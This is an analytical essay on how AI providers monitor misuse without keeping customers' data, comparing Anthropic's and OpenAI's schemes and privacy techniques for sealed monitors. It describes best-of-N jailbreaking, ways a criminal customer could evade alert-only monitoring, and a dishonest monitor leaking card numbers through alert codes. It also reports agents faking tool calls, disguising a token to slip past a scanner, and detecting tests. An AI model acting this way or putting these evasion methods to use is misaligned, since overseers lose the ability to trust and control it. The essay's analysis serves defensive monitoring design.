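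CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, for the general point that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. The companies disagreed about what to retain and who should hold it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the policy that took effect on 9 June 2026 for Mythos-class models. These include Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. Anthropic already kept conversations from consumer accounts. The change affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

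One of Anthropic's reasons for keeping customers' text is to catch best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But this is a weak reason for keeping text, because counting each account's refused requests would reveal many of these attacks.

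Anthropic's argument is stronger for state espionage and extortion campaigns, which the company says become visible only across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that checked only one agent's task would have had little information about what the credentials were for.

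Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some misuse begins when someone steals a business customer's credentials. The thief's requests then appear to come from a trusted company, so the provider needs a record of that company's normal behaviour to notice the change.

Under the June policy, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text by default. If automated systems flagged a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded the access. Anthropic would delete the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. Anthropic also said it wouldn't train models on the data.

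Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a report in which Anthropic predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also warned of real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt the same policy.

### Why banks, hospitals and law firms objected

According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. This overstates the GDPR, which permits storage under certain conditions. But a company may have promised its clients more than the law requires.

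Anthropic says its customers object partly because many of them work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material or drug safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers, unlike the customers' own, lack the training and clearance to read it. Customers also object to the extra work, since letting another company store sensitive data may require them to notify all of their own customers, amend contracts and audit that company's storage.

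The bank in the example handles a thousand disputes a day, so a 30-day rule would leave the provider holding records of about 30,000 disputes at any time. These would include the cardholder's file and the letter about her separation. If that run were flagged, a stranger at the provider could read her file, and a court could order the provider to hand it over. The bank would struggle to tell her in advance how likely either was.

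### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) acknowledged that the company's existing ZDR-compatible systems evaluated each interaction individually, and that some serious risks appear only across several. Its examples were people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. OpenAI also worried about agents that keep acting after someone tells them to stop.

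OpenAI objected to making customers hand over sensitive content, which it said many organisations could not do without breaking their security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it needs some context over time but can get it without access to customers' data. According to Gogia, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case records and the vendor to keep the alert.

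OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), would work as follows for the bank.

1. The bank's harness sends a request, and OpenAI's existing filters check it individually.
2. The model answers. The prompt and response go into storage that the bank controls.
3. Automated software reads the bank's related interactions together and looks for patterns of misuse.
4. If it finds one, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives a safety signal, which contains only the category and severity of the suspected misuse.
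5. OpenAI decides from the signal whether to take action, such as restricting the bank's access.
6. The bank investigates with its own records. If it wants to appeal or explain a legitimate activity, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. In both versions, the software has to read the text to review it, so OpenAI's promise is that its staff won't see the text.

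A customer would lose some privacy by using the appeals process. If OpenAI cut off the bank because its agent's questions about stolen cards looked like fraud, the bank's best defence would be to show the disputes that prompted those questions. Even if it removed the cardholders' names, it would still be disclosing records that the system was designed to keep private.

PSP is available only to eligible API and business customers. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that the ZDR framework doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT users, including Plus and Pro subscribers.

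### Anthropic moves the records to its customers

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. According to The Stack, customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but can do so in their own cloud accounts. Some other reports, less accurately, treated the announcement as the end of the retention rule.

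Anthropic also gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until EFS was ready. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period. The company may have judged these customers low-risk or feared losing them to OpenAI. Either way, it ran its frontier models for some customers for several months without the safeguard it had introduced in June.

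The public beta opened on 23 November. A customer's prompts and responses go to the customer's own account with a cloud company, and the customer must keep them for 30 days, according to Metz. The customer sets the access rules and holds the encryption keys, and Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copies once the transfer is complete. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. The software analyses a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents doing more than their users intended.

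When the software detects a possible threat, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that this contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts, decides what to do and reports to Anthropic. Anthropic receives an alert and monitoring metadata, but not the text of the transcripts.

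The customer's control is incomplete. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the safety records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses. It also reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. The bank would again be storing reasoning that it can't read, this time under its own keys. To review a flagged run, it would presumably match the identifiers to its ordinary logs, which contain the prompts and responses but not the hidden reasoning.

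Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company charges for storing and moving the data. Anthropic told Metz that it expects this cost to be "immaterial", which is plausible for storage. The bank's requests come to about 1.23 billion tokens a day if each one repeats the earlier exchange. At four bytes a token, 30 days of requests would take up about 150 gigabytes. At an assumed 2p per gigabyte, storing them would cost £3 a month. Hiring people to handle the alerts would cost far more, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to handle them.

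*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should know where and how long the provider keeps it, and what the provider does with it. The table compares Anthropic's original policy with the two later systems on these points, and on who finds out about suspected misuse and who investigates it.

| | Anthropic's June policy | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
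|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's storage, or encrypted with OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if eligible and it chooses to | The customer | The customer |
| How long it stays | 30 days, or longer if flagged | The August announcement gives no period | 30 days |
| What the software reads | Prompts and outputs across many requests | Prompts and responses across related interactions | Prompts, responses and possibly reasoning, over a rolling window |
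| What the provider's staff receive | The flagged text | A category and severity | An alert and metadata |
| What the customer receives | The policy promises no alert | The full alert | A Safety Case |
| Who investigates | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer | The customer, which reports back |
| How a customer appeals | The policy describes no process | It can share text with OpenAI | The September announcement describes no process |

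By November, the companies' positions were much closer than in August. One remaining difference is who runs the software. When a customer uses EFS through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays within that company's environment, so a bank that already keeps its records with Amazon would not have to trust a new company with them.

### The exceptions to zero data retention

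ZDR has always allowed providers to keep some data. According to OpenAI's documentation as of late November, customers who get OpenAI's approval and accept additional requirements can have their content kept out of its abuse-monitoring logs. OpenAI distinguishes this content from metadata derived from it, such as the output of a classifier (software that sorts text into categories). It could therefore keep a running score for each account, like the one in the example above, without storing a prompt. OpenAI doesn't say in the documentation whether it does this.

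The main exceptions for content are as follows.

| Exception | When it applies | What OpenAI may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected child sexual abuse images | A classifier flags an uploaded image | The image, for manual review |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity by specific customers | Content that its classifiers flag, which staff may read |
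| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI withdraws ZDR for a model from specific customers | Content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages |
| Ineligible endpoints | The customer uses a feature that ZDR doesn't cover | The feature's stored data, in many cases until the customer deletes it |
| Temporary storage | The customer uses certain functions of eligible endpoints | For example, audio outputs for an hour |

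OpenAI has little choice about the first exception, because the law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. It has much more discretion over the second and third. It must notify the affected customers in writing beforehand, but it decides which customers and models to exclude. A bank that chose OpenAI because the company promised in August to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) on frontier models could therefore lose ZDR on the model it uses.

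Private Retention used to be called Eyes Off, because staff are not allowed to review the content unless the law requires it. According to the documentation, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review for one endpoint. Unlike the August preview, the documentation doesn't mention keys held by the customer, but it refers readers to Appendix A of the PSP technical white paper.

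Ineligible endpoints are a particular problem for agents. OpenAI has a separate endpoint for each type of request, and the one for agents isn't eligible for ZDR, Private Retention or Safety Retention. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and its working data until the customer deletes it. The endpoints for stored conversations, files and batches of requests aren't eligible for ZDR either. The two endpoints that a company would normally use to connect its own harness to a model are eligible for ZDR.

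EFS has a similar gap. Exame reports that EFS covers requests through Anthropic's Messages API but doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. Anthropic's ordinary ZDR agreements also have exceptions. The company keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, and it may store data for up to 24 hours when a customer asks for answers in a fixed structure.

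The bank runs its 40-step agent on its own harness, so it could use either company's private option. If the bank later moved the agent to a hosted service to save on engineering, it would lose much of that protection, perhaps without the disputes team noticing, and the provider would get a fuller record to monitor.

### When the customer holds the evidence

Separating the alert from the evidence works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank employee's stolen credentials, the bank wants to catch the thief and can check whether the employee was on holiday. It can also recognise its own security testers, which the provider cannot do from their requests. Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under EFS, the customer's staff can do this for people whose records they already have the right to see.

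This arrangement works less well when the agent itself is at fault. The bank could see that its agent had opened files outside its task, but it couldn't read the reasoning that might explain why. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' reasoning was the best evidence of their motives. The provider could understand such evidence and use it to correct the model, but would receive only an alert. Unless the bank chose to share the run, the same fault could continue in other customers' agents. The bank might prefer not to share it if doing so would be embarrassing or expose its fraud rules.

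Misuse is also harder to catch when an attacker works through several customers. Suppose he steals credentials from ten customers and sends two of the 20 requests through each. Software that reads each customer's records separately would reach odds of only 4 to 99,999 and raise no alarm. If it read all 20 requests together, the odds would be about 10 to 1. The provider could recover some of the lost evidence by collecting a score from every customer, including those with no alert, but it would still have to work out that one person was using all ten accounts. Both companies say their systems look across accounts, but neither makes clear in its announcement whether this includes accounts of different customers.

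The loss is greatest when the customer is the wrongdoer. A company that used a model to plan break-ins would receive the alert about its own conduct. It would learn which conversations the software had flagged and could use this to avoid detection next time. It could tell the provider that the alert was a false alarm and offer a few harmless transcripts as proof. Since it controls the storage, it could presumably also delete the records or withdraw the keys. That would look suspicious, and the provider could cut off its access, but neither announcement explains how the provider would respond.

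If the provider acted on the alert alone, it would often be wrong. Suppose it has 1,000 approved customers, one of which is criminal, and its monitor flags 90% of criminal customers and 1% of honest ones. On average, it would flag about ten honest customers and 0.9 criminal ones, so only about one in twelve flagged customers would be criminal. Under the June policy, a reviewer could have read the flagged text to tell them apart. Under the newer systems, the provider has to ask every flagged customer for an explanation, and the criminal customer has the most reason to prepare a good one.

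A security company that set off the monitor once by doing its normal work would probably do so again, just as a tester who sends one suspicious request sends many. A second alert would therefore be less informative than one independent of the first, which, with the same detection rates, would raise the odds that the customer is criminal from about 1:11 to about 8:1.

OpenAI's partial solution, Safety Retention, lets the company keep and read flagged content from a customer it has reason to investigate, without storing everyone else's. This is a better compromise than keeping every customer's records for 30 days, because it exposes far fewer innocent people. However, OpenAI gives the customer advance notice, so a criminal has time to stop or move elsewhere. OpenAI also presumably can't recover the earlier prompts that led to its suspicion, since it didn't keep them. An investigator might then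 need legal authority to get the customer's own copies, if they still exist.

How much this matters depends on who gets ZDR. Large banks and hospitals have much to lose from a criminal investigation, and a provider can refuse ZDR to a company it knows nothing about. Anthropic also plans to support products from other companies whose customers are eligible for EFS. The wrongdoer could then be a client of the company that receives the alert. That company might investigate honestly, but it would be reporting on a source of its income.

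### How well do the systems work?

Neither company appears to have published a detection rate for its system. OpenAI's August announcement and Anthropic's September one include no figures on misuse caught or false alarms raised, nor do the reports on the November beta. According to Abdullahi, the investment firm Bridgewater and the technology companies Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS during private testing, but he doesn't report their results. The customers who endorse EFS in Anthropic's announcement mostly praise the control it gives them over their data, which they had asked for. They may have little way of knowing how many attacks the software misses.

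A useful test would run the same traffic, including planted attacks, through single-request filters alone and then with cross-request review added. The difference in detection, at the same rate of false alarms, would show how much the stored records help to catch misuse. Repeating the test with a day, a week and 30 days of records would show whether keeping records beyond a week improves detection enough to justify the added exposure. The provider could use invented customers for the test and publish the results without exposing real customers' data.

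There is also little public information about how much traffic the new systems cover. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company now monitors frontier models across "most" internal and external deployment settings. OpenAI had planned to begin rolling out PSP in September, but the statement doesn't show how many ZDR customers get more than the older check of one request at a time.

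Customers also need evidence that the software reads and passes on only what the provider says it does. Gogia thinks this verification is the hard part, since security companies have worked from derived signals for a generation. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, acknowledges in the summary of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that appeals, incidents and software updates are among the unsolved problems. A customer that has checked that one version sends out only a category and a severity would have to check again when the provider replaces it.

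Moving the storage also doesn't hide the text while the model is processing it, and it wouldn't have stopped the prompt interception that Dragos found. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even during processing.

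## Can steps be checked without anyone being able to read them?

Software has to process a step to check it, but the text need not reach a person, or even the company that runs the machine. Four techniques limit who can read it: protected hardware, cryptographic proofs, reports that describe only large groups of runs, and the removal of private details before storage. With each technique, someone can still see some information, and some of the techniques make misconduct harder to find.

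### Sealing the monitor in with the model

Encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a server normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever controls the server can then copy it. Confidential computing does the work inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware whose memory stays encrypted under keys that the machine's operator can't obtain. For the bank, one request would go through these steps:

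1. The bank's harness asks the service which software it is running. It includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the hash and the random number with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The signed report is the attestation.
3. The harness checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of versions the bank accepts. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a client that does this on the customer's side before it sends any data.
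4. The harness encrypts the request so that only the software inside the environment can decrypt it.
5. The model writes its answer inside the environment, and the software encrypts the answer before it leaves.

The model's developer also needs protection, because the model's weights have to be on the same hardware. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes encrypting the model so that it can't be used until the environment passes attestation.

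A safety monitor can run in the same place. It would read the bank's records, the model's raw reasoning and the final answer, and send out only a safety signal, so neither company would have to show its secrets to the other.

However, a hash only identifies a program, so somebody still has to establish that the program has no hidden way of sending text out. If the provider publishes the source code, and anyone who compiles it gets the same hash, outside experts can inspect the code for hidden channels. But attackers could then practise against the published monitor. The provider could instead show the code to an independent auditor, who would publish the hashes of the versions that pass, but the bank would then have to trust the auditor as well as the hardware.

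### Private Inference and its predecessors

OpenAI presented its version, Private Inference, on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November chief executive Sam Altman announced a test with a small group of business customers. OpenAI is adding hardware for a wider release but has given no date. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), which summarises OpenAI's product page, describes it as an alpha version with no published price.

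OpenAI offers Private Inference alongside Private Safety Processing, its system for reviewing related requests. If the safety software reads the same text as the model, it needs as much protection as the model. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, OpenAI hasn't named the customers or disclosed the technical design, so outsiders can't tell whether the safety software runs in the same environment as the model.

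Apple, Google and Meta already run similar systems for consumers, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. An Apple device sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes the software so researchers can examine it. Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025, lets WhatsApp's AI features process messages that Meta says it can't read.

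Outsiders can check some of these systems much more easily than others. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open design, treats Apple's system as the state of the art. The paper finds Google's assurances difficult to verify because the code is closed and there is no compiled program to inspect, and it describes Anthropic's white paper as a high-level overview with no deployable system. TikTok published the code for its design in December 2025, according to *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026).

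TikTok's design also separates a user's identity from the request. This benefits the user but would hinder the monitoring discussed in the last section, which depends on knowing that twenty suspicious requests came from one account. A business service could give each account a random label that only the sealed monitor can use, so the monitor could link the requests without access to the user's identity.

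### What the hardware can't promise

Confidential computing hides text from the provider's staff, the cloud host and anyone who intercepts the traffic. *Private AI clouds* points out that users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system. The monitoring system matters a great deal here because it is a program with permission to send information out.

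Researchers have repeatedly found ways around the hardware's protections. In some attacks, they infer secrets from how long an operation takes or the order in which a program uses memory. Other attacks require physical access. In TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to watch the traffic between a processor and its memory. They recovered keys used to sign attestations, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

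Chip manufacturers generally don't promise to prevent physical attacks. Attaching a device to the memory, for example, requires physical access to the machines, which the company that owns them has. The bank therefore gets strong protection against a curious employee or a remote intruder, and weaker protection against a provider or government determined to read its data.

Encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible. The proposed confidential-computing standard on the Cloud Security Alliance's website covers leaks through timing, payment records and other metadata. An observer who saw a burst of 40 requests followed by a letter could guess that the bank had settled a dispute, but not whose.

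The computing cost seems modest. OLLM (2025), which sells access to Phala's protected models, puts the performance loss at around 0.5 to 5%. This is a vendor's figure, but even at 5% the bank would pay only £6 more a day to have a model read its 60 million tokens of finished runs. Suitable hardware and the engineers to run it are likely to cost more.

A customer also has to check where the protection ends. OpenGradient's *Private Inference* describes a service that sends requests through a protected gateway to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The gateway hides who the customer is, but the model's provider still receives the text of the request. If the bank used this service, the provider would receive the cardholder's name in her file without knowing which bank had sent it.

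Attestation also doesn't show the bank how well a monitor works. It can confirm that version 12 of the software checked the run, but version 12 may miss most misconduct. And the monitor can check only what enters the environment, so if the hotel's server returns false cancellation terms, sealing the check won't reveal that.

### Proving that the check took place

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The bank could use one to show an auditor that it ran an agreed monitor on a dispute, without handing over the log. The auditor could then rely on a mathematical proof instead of the chip manufacturer's key.

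1. The bank computes a commitment to the log, c = Commit(L, r), where L is the log and r is a random number. The commitment is short and reveals nothing useful about the log, but the bank can't later find a different log that fits it.
2. The bank sends c to the auditor when the run ends.
3. The bank runs the agreed monitor, M, and gets a verdict, v, such as "no rule broken".
4. It then produces a proof of the statement "I know an L and an r such that Commit(L, r) = c and M(L) = v".
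5. The auditor checks the proof using c, M and v, without seeing L or r.

If the bank had changed the log after step 2 or run a different monitor, it would have almost no chance of producing a proof that passed. The auditor has to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but doesn't need to trust the bank's hardware. The monitor can stay secret too, because its developer commits to the model's weights and the statement refers to that commitment. But whoever produces the proof needs both the log and the weights, so the bank and the developer would still have to decide who can see both, or produce the proof in protected hardware.

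The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the prover has to account for every calculation the monitor makes, and a language model makes billions for each token. zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang described in 2024, could prove a pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. Another system, zkGPT, was reported in 2025 to prove a pass through GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019, in less than 25 seconds.

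If each proof takes 15 minutes, proofs for the bank's 1,000 daily disputes would take 250 hours of processor time a day. At an assumed £2 an hour, that would cost £500 a day, compared with £120 to have a model read the runs without proof. The actual cost would probably be much higher, because a dispute produces 60,000 tokens of text, far more than these demonstrations normally handle.

The bank could save money by proving only some of its verdicts. It would send the auditor all 1,000 commitments and verdicts, and the auditor would then choose 50 disputes at random for the bank to prove. If the bank had lied about 20 verdicts, the auditor would have about a 65% chance of choosing at least one of them, which the bank could not prove. If the bank kept lying at that rate, the auditor would almost certainly catch it within several days.

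Proving the result of a simple rule also takes far less computation than proving a language model's judgment. Flynt's test compares an agent's retrievals with a written list. The bank could prove that its agent had requested the hotel's terms before paying a refund, without proving anything about a neural network. I expect the first practical uses to be of this kind, since auditors can agree on the rule in advance and the computation is small.

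No proof can show that the log is true. If the bank commits to a log with a step missing, it can still give a valid proof that the monitor found nothing wrong in that log. The agents in the Hugging Face case faked tool calls, and a proof about their transcripts would have applied to the fake calls too. Signatures would help. If the provider signed each response and the hotel's server signed its terms, the bank could prove that the messages in its log were genuine, and numbering them would expose a gap. If the hotel signed a false statement, however, these checks would not catch it.

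### Patterns without individual runs

An overseer sometimes only needs to know what agents are doing in general, which takes less information about each one. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A language model extracts features such as the topic from each conversation. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model summarizes each group, under instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another check looks for private information in the summaries. Anthropic's staff can then explore a map of topics without opening the conversations.

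Anthropic estimated that running Clio costs about $50 for 100,000 conversations. It used Clio to find networks of accounts producing spam, which were hard to spot from single conversations. Its later studies of how people use Claude at work built on the same method. These systems hide individual conversations from analysts and readers, but the provider still has to hold the text, and users have to trust the model to leave out private details.

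Clio's safeguards rest on tests of how often private details get through. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead, by adding randomness to the results. Take two sets of runs, D and D′, that are identical except that D′ contains one more run. An analysis A satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set of possible results S:

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S)

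The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε means nobody can learn much from the result about whether a particular run was included. To publish the number of disputes about hotels, for example, the bank could add random noise that is typically about 1/ε in size. With ε = 0.5, the published count would usually be within a few disputes of the truth, which hardly matters when the true number is 300. Urania, a system that Google researchers described in 2025, produces summaries like Clio's with this guarantee.

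The guarantee also prevents an overseer from reliably finding a single bad run. Suppose D contains no harmful runs, D′ contains one, and the analysis raises a false alarm on D 1% of the time. With ε = 0.5, the chance of an alarm on D′ is at most e^0.5 × 1%, or about 1.65%. Better software can't raise this limit, because the definition requires the results to look nearly the same with and without the harmful run.

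Detecting the run 90% of the time with the same rate of false alarms would require e^ε to be at least 90, which makes ε about 4.5. An observer could then become up to 90 times more confident that a particular innocent run was in the data, so the promise to the cardholder would offer little protection.

With 20 harmful runs, the limit is e^(20ε). At ε = 0.5 that is about 22,000, which is too high to restrict detection. A monitor can therefore use differential privacy and still find a widespread fault, such as an agent that keeps opening the wrong customer's file. But if the guarantee protects accounts instead of runs, all 20 requests from one attacker count as a single addition to the data, and the attacker gets the same protection as everyone else.

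### Removing names before anyone stores them

Redaction is the simplest technique. Software finds private details in a log and replaces them before storage, so a thief, a court or a later reviewer gets only the redacted log. The original text still passes through the software, so the bank must trust whoever runs it.

OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a model that labels the parts of a text that contain names, contact details, addresses, private dates, account numbers, or secrets such as passwords. OpenAI trained it on a mixture of public and invented text. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* says the filter can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details. A filter that only labels text costs much less to run than a model that reasons about each step.

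Hospital records provide some of the best measurements of how often such filters fail, because researchers have marked the identifiers in them by hand. In 2017, Dernoncourt and colleagues reported that a neural network found about 97% of the identifiers in one collection of patient notes and 99% in another. Even at these rates, a filter will probably miss something in a long log. If the log of a dispute contains 100 identifiers and the filter catches each with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is 63%. If it catches each with 97% probability, that chance rises to 95%.

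Details that identify someone only in context, such as the cardholder's three hotel bills, are harder to catch. The *AgentPrivArena* auditor's miss rate of nearly 30% isn't directly comparable with the hospital figures, because that test used a broader definition of private information. However, its data resembles an agent's log more closely than patient notes do.

Redaction can also remove evidence of a mistake. If the agent opens another customer's file by mistake and the filter replaces both customers' names with "[NAME]", an auditor reading the log would think the agent had looked up the same customer twice. The bank can avoid this by giving each customer a consistent code, such as "Customer A" or "Customer B", though these codes make it easier to link the facts about each person.

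Similarly, a filter that deletes every access token from the log also deletes the proof that an agent sent the bank's token to a stranger. The bank could instead replace each token with a code calculated from it using a secret key. The same token would always get the same code, so an auditor could trace where it went. This works only if the filter recognises the token. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a token to get it past a scanner, and the same disguise could get a token past the filter, leaving the secret in the stored log.

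It therefore makes sense for the bank to run the monitor on the full text first, then redact the text before storing it. But the bank could not examine the removed details later, when it may have a better monitor or a reason to suspect something new.

### Can privacy technology make monitoring better?

Tetali argues in his talk that privacy technology can improve both privacy and safety, and that safety does not require broad access to users' data. The sealed monitor is the best support for his claim. If the model and the monitor both moved into protected hardware, fewer people could see the cardholder's file and the monitor could read more of the run. Companies that refuse ordinary monitors might accept a sealed one, which would extend monitoring to runs that nobody checks now.

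The argument is weaker once the monitor detects something, because an alarm starts an investigation and the techniques differ in what evidence they leave for investigators.

| Technique | Can it flag a single bad run? | What can an investigator then read? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Yes | The customer's copy, or whatever the environment is programmed to release |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if the agreed monitor detects it | Whatever the holder of the log chooses to show |
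| Aggregate analysis | Rarely | Descriptions of groups |
| Redaction | Yes, if the evidence survives | The log without the removed details |

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explains that the company's systems can discard customers' text after analysing it. The provider then has nothing to consult if the customer disputes an alert.

An alternative is to encrypt each run under its own key and split the key between the bank and an independent reviewer. If the monitor flagged the hotel dispute, both would have to agree before anyone could read that run, and the runs for the other 999 disputes that day would stay encrypted. That would protect innocent customers well, but a bank under suspicion could refuse to provide its part. A stricter design would let the reviewer and a court open the run together, without the bank's agreement.

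Correcting a faulty monitor is harder when its engineers can't read the steps it misjudged. Suppose it flags 3% of the bank's disputes because it treats every mention of a stolen card as a plan to commit fraud. The engineers would see unusually many alerts but not know why. They could test the monitor on invented disputes, ask the bank to donate some examples, or run the old and new versions together inside the environment and release only the number of times they disagreed. None of these would reliably show them the attacks that both versions missed.

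Every correction also changes the software's hash. If the bank takes a week to approve each version, a serious security flaw could stay unfixed for that week. If the bank accepts new versions automatically, the provider could send it a version that copies out the text. A public log of versions, like Apple's, would leave evidence that the provider couldn't quietly remove, but it wouldn't stop a bad version.

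The alerts themselves can also leak information. If an alert can have any of 20 categories and five levels of severity, each run has 101 possible outcomes, including no alert. A dishonest monitor could use these outcomes as a code that would look like ordinary alerts from outside. Eight runs would be enough to send any 16-digit card number, because 101⁸ is slightly more than 10¹⁶.

An honest monitor also reveals something whenever it raises an alarm. If the bank used the same service for its staff's medical claims, the provider would learn something very private about an employee from an alert labelled "self-harm", even with no text attached. Using fewer categories, delaying alerts and limiting their number reduce the leak. A single yes or no at the end of the day would reveal at most one bit, but it would arrive too late to stop a refund and wouldn't identify which of the bank's 1,000 disputes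 to open.

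## How can outside evaluators test an agent whose steps are withheld?

When a company says that outsiders have tested its agent, the testers may have spent a few days sending prompts to the public product or several months inside the company reading its training records. How much time and access they had strongly affects what they can conclude.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to other words it might have written. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's weights and activations and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers company material such as training data, code and internal test results.

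*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the reasoning trace as something that evaluators with black-box access sometimes get. The table lists the trace separately because it can support claims that outputs alone can't.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | A claim it could support about the bank's agent | What it leaves open |
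|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Outputs, including tool calls in the evaluator's own tests | It paid refunds without an identity check in 3% of test disputes | Why, and how it handles disputes unlike the tests |
| Raw reasoning trace | The reasoning the model wrote down | Its reasoning mentioned the rule before it skipped the check | Reasoning it didn't write down |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as word probabilities | It came close to skipping the check in many other runs | What inside the model caused this |
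| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | A determined search found no input that makes it pay a known fraudster | Whether the provider runs the same model with the same safeguards |
| Company records | Training data, internal tests, monitoring logs and staff interviews | Training rewarded fast refunds, and the provider's monitors missed the result | Anything nobody recorded |

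Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are poor at finding unusual failures, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With white-box access, an evaluator can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, and use this to search for a complaint letter that makes the agent pay a fraudster. Extra training can also reveal harmful abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. A developer who knows the black-box tests can correct the model's behaviour on them without correcting the underlying fault.

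To be 95% confident that an agent fails in less than a share *p* of disputes, an evaluator needs about 3/*p* random test disputes without a failure. This is because, if the failure rate were *p*, the chance that *n* such disputes all go well would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The evaluator would need 300 disputes for a rate of 1%, but 30,000, a month of the bank's disputes, for a rate of one in 10,000. Even then, the result applies only to disputes like those in the test.

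*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. The paper notes that the same black-box test works on any model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how the system behaves in practice. The last advantage is weaker when a model can detect the test.

More recent proposals cover more than access to the model. Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate requirements, because an evaluator with full access but only a few days may learn little. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

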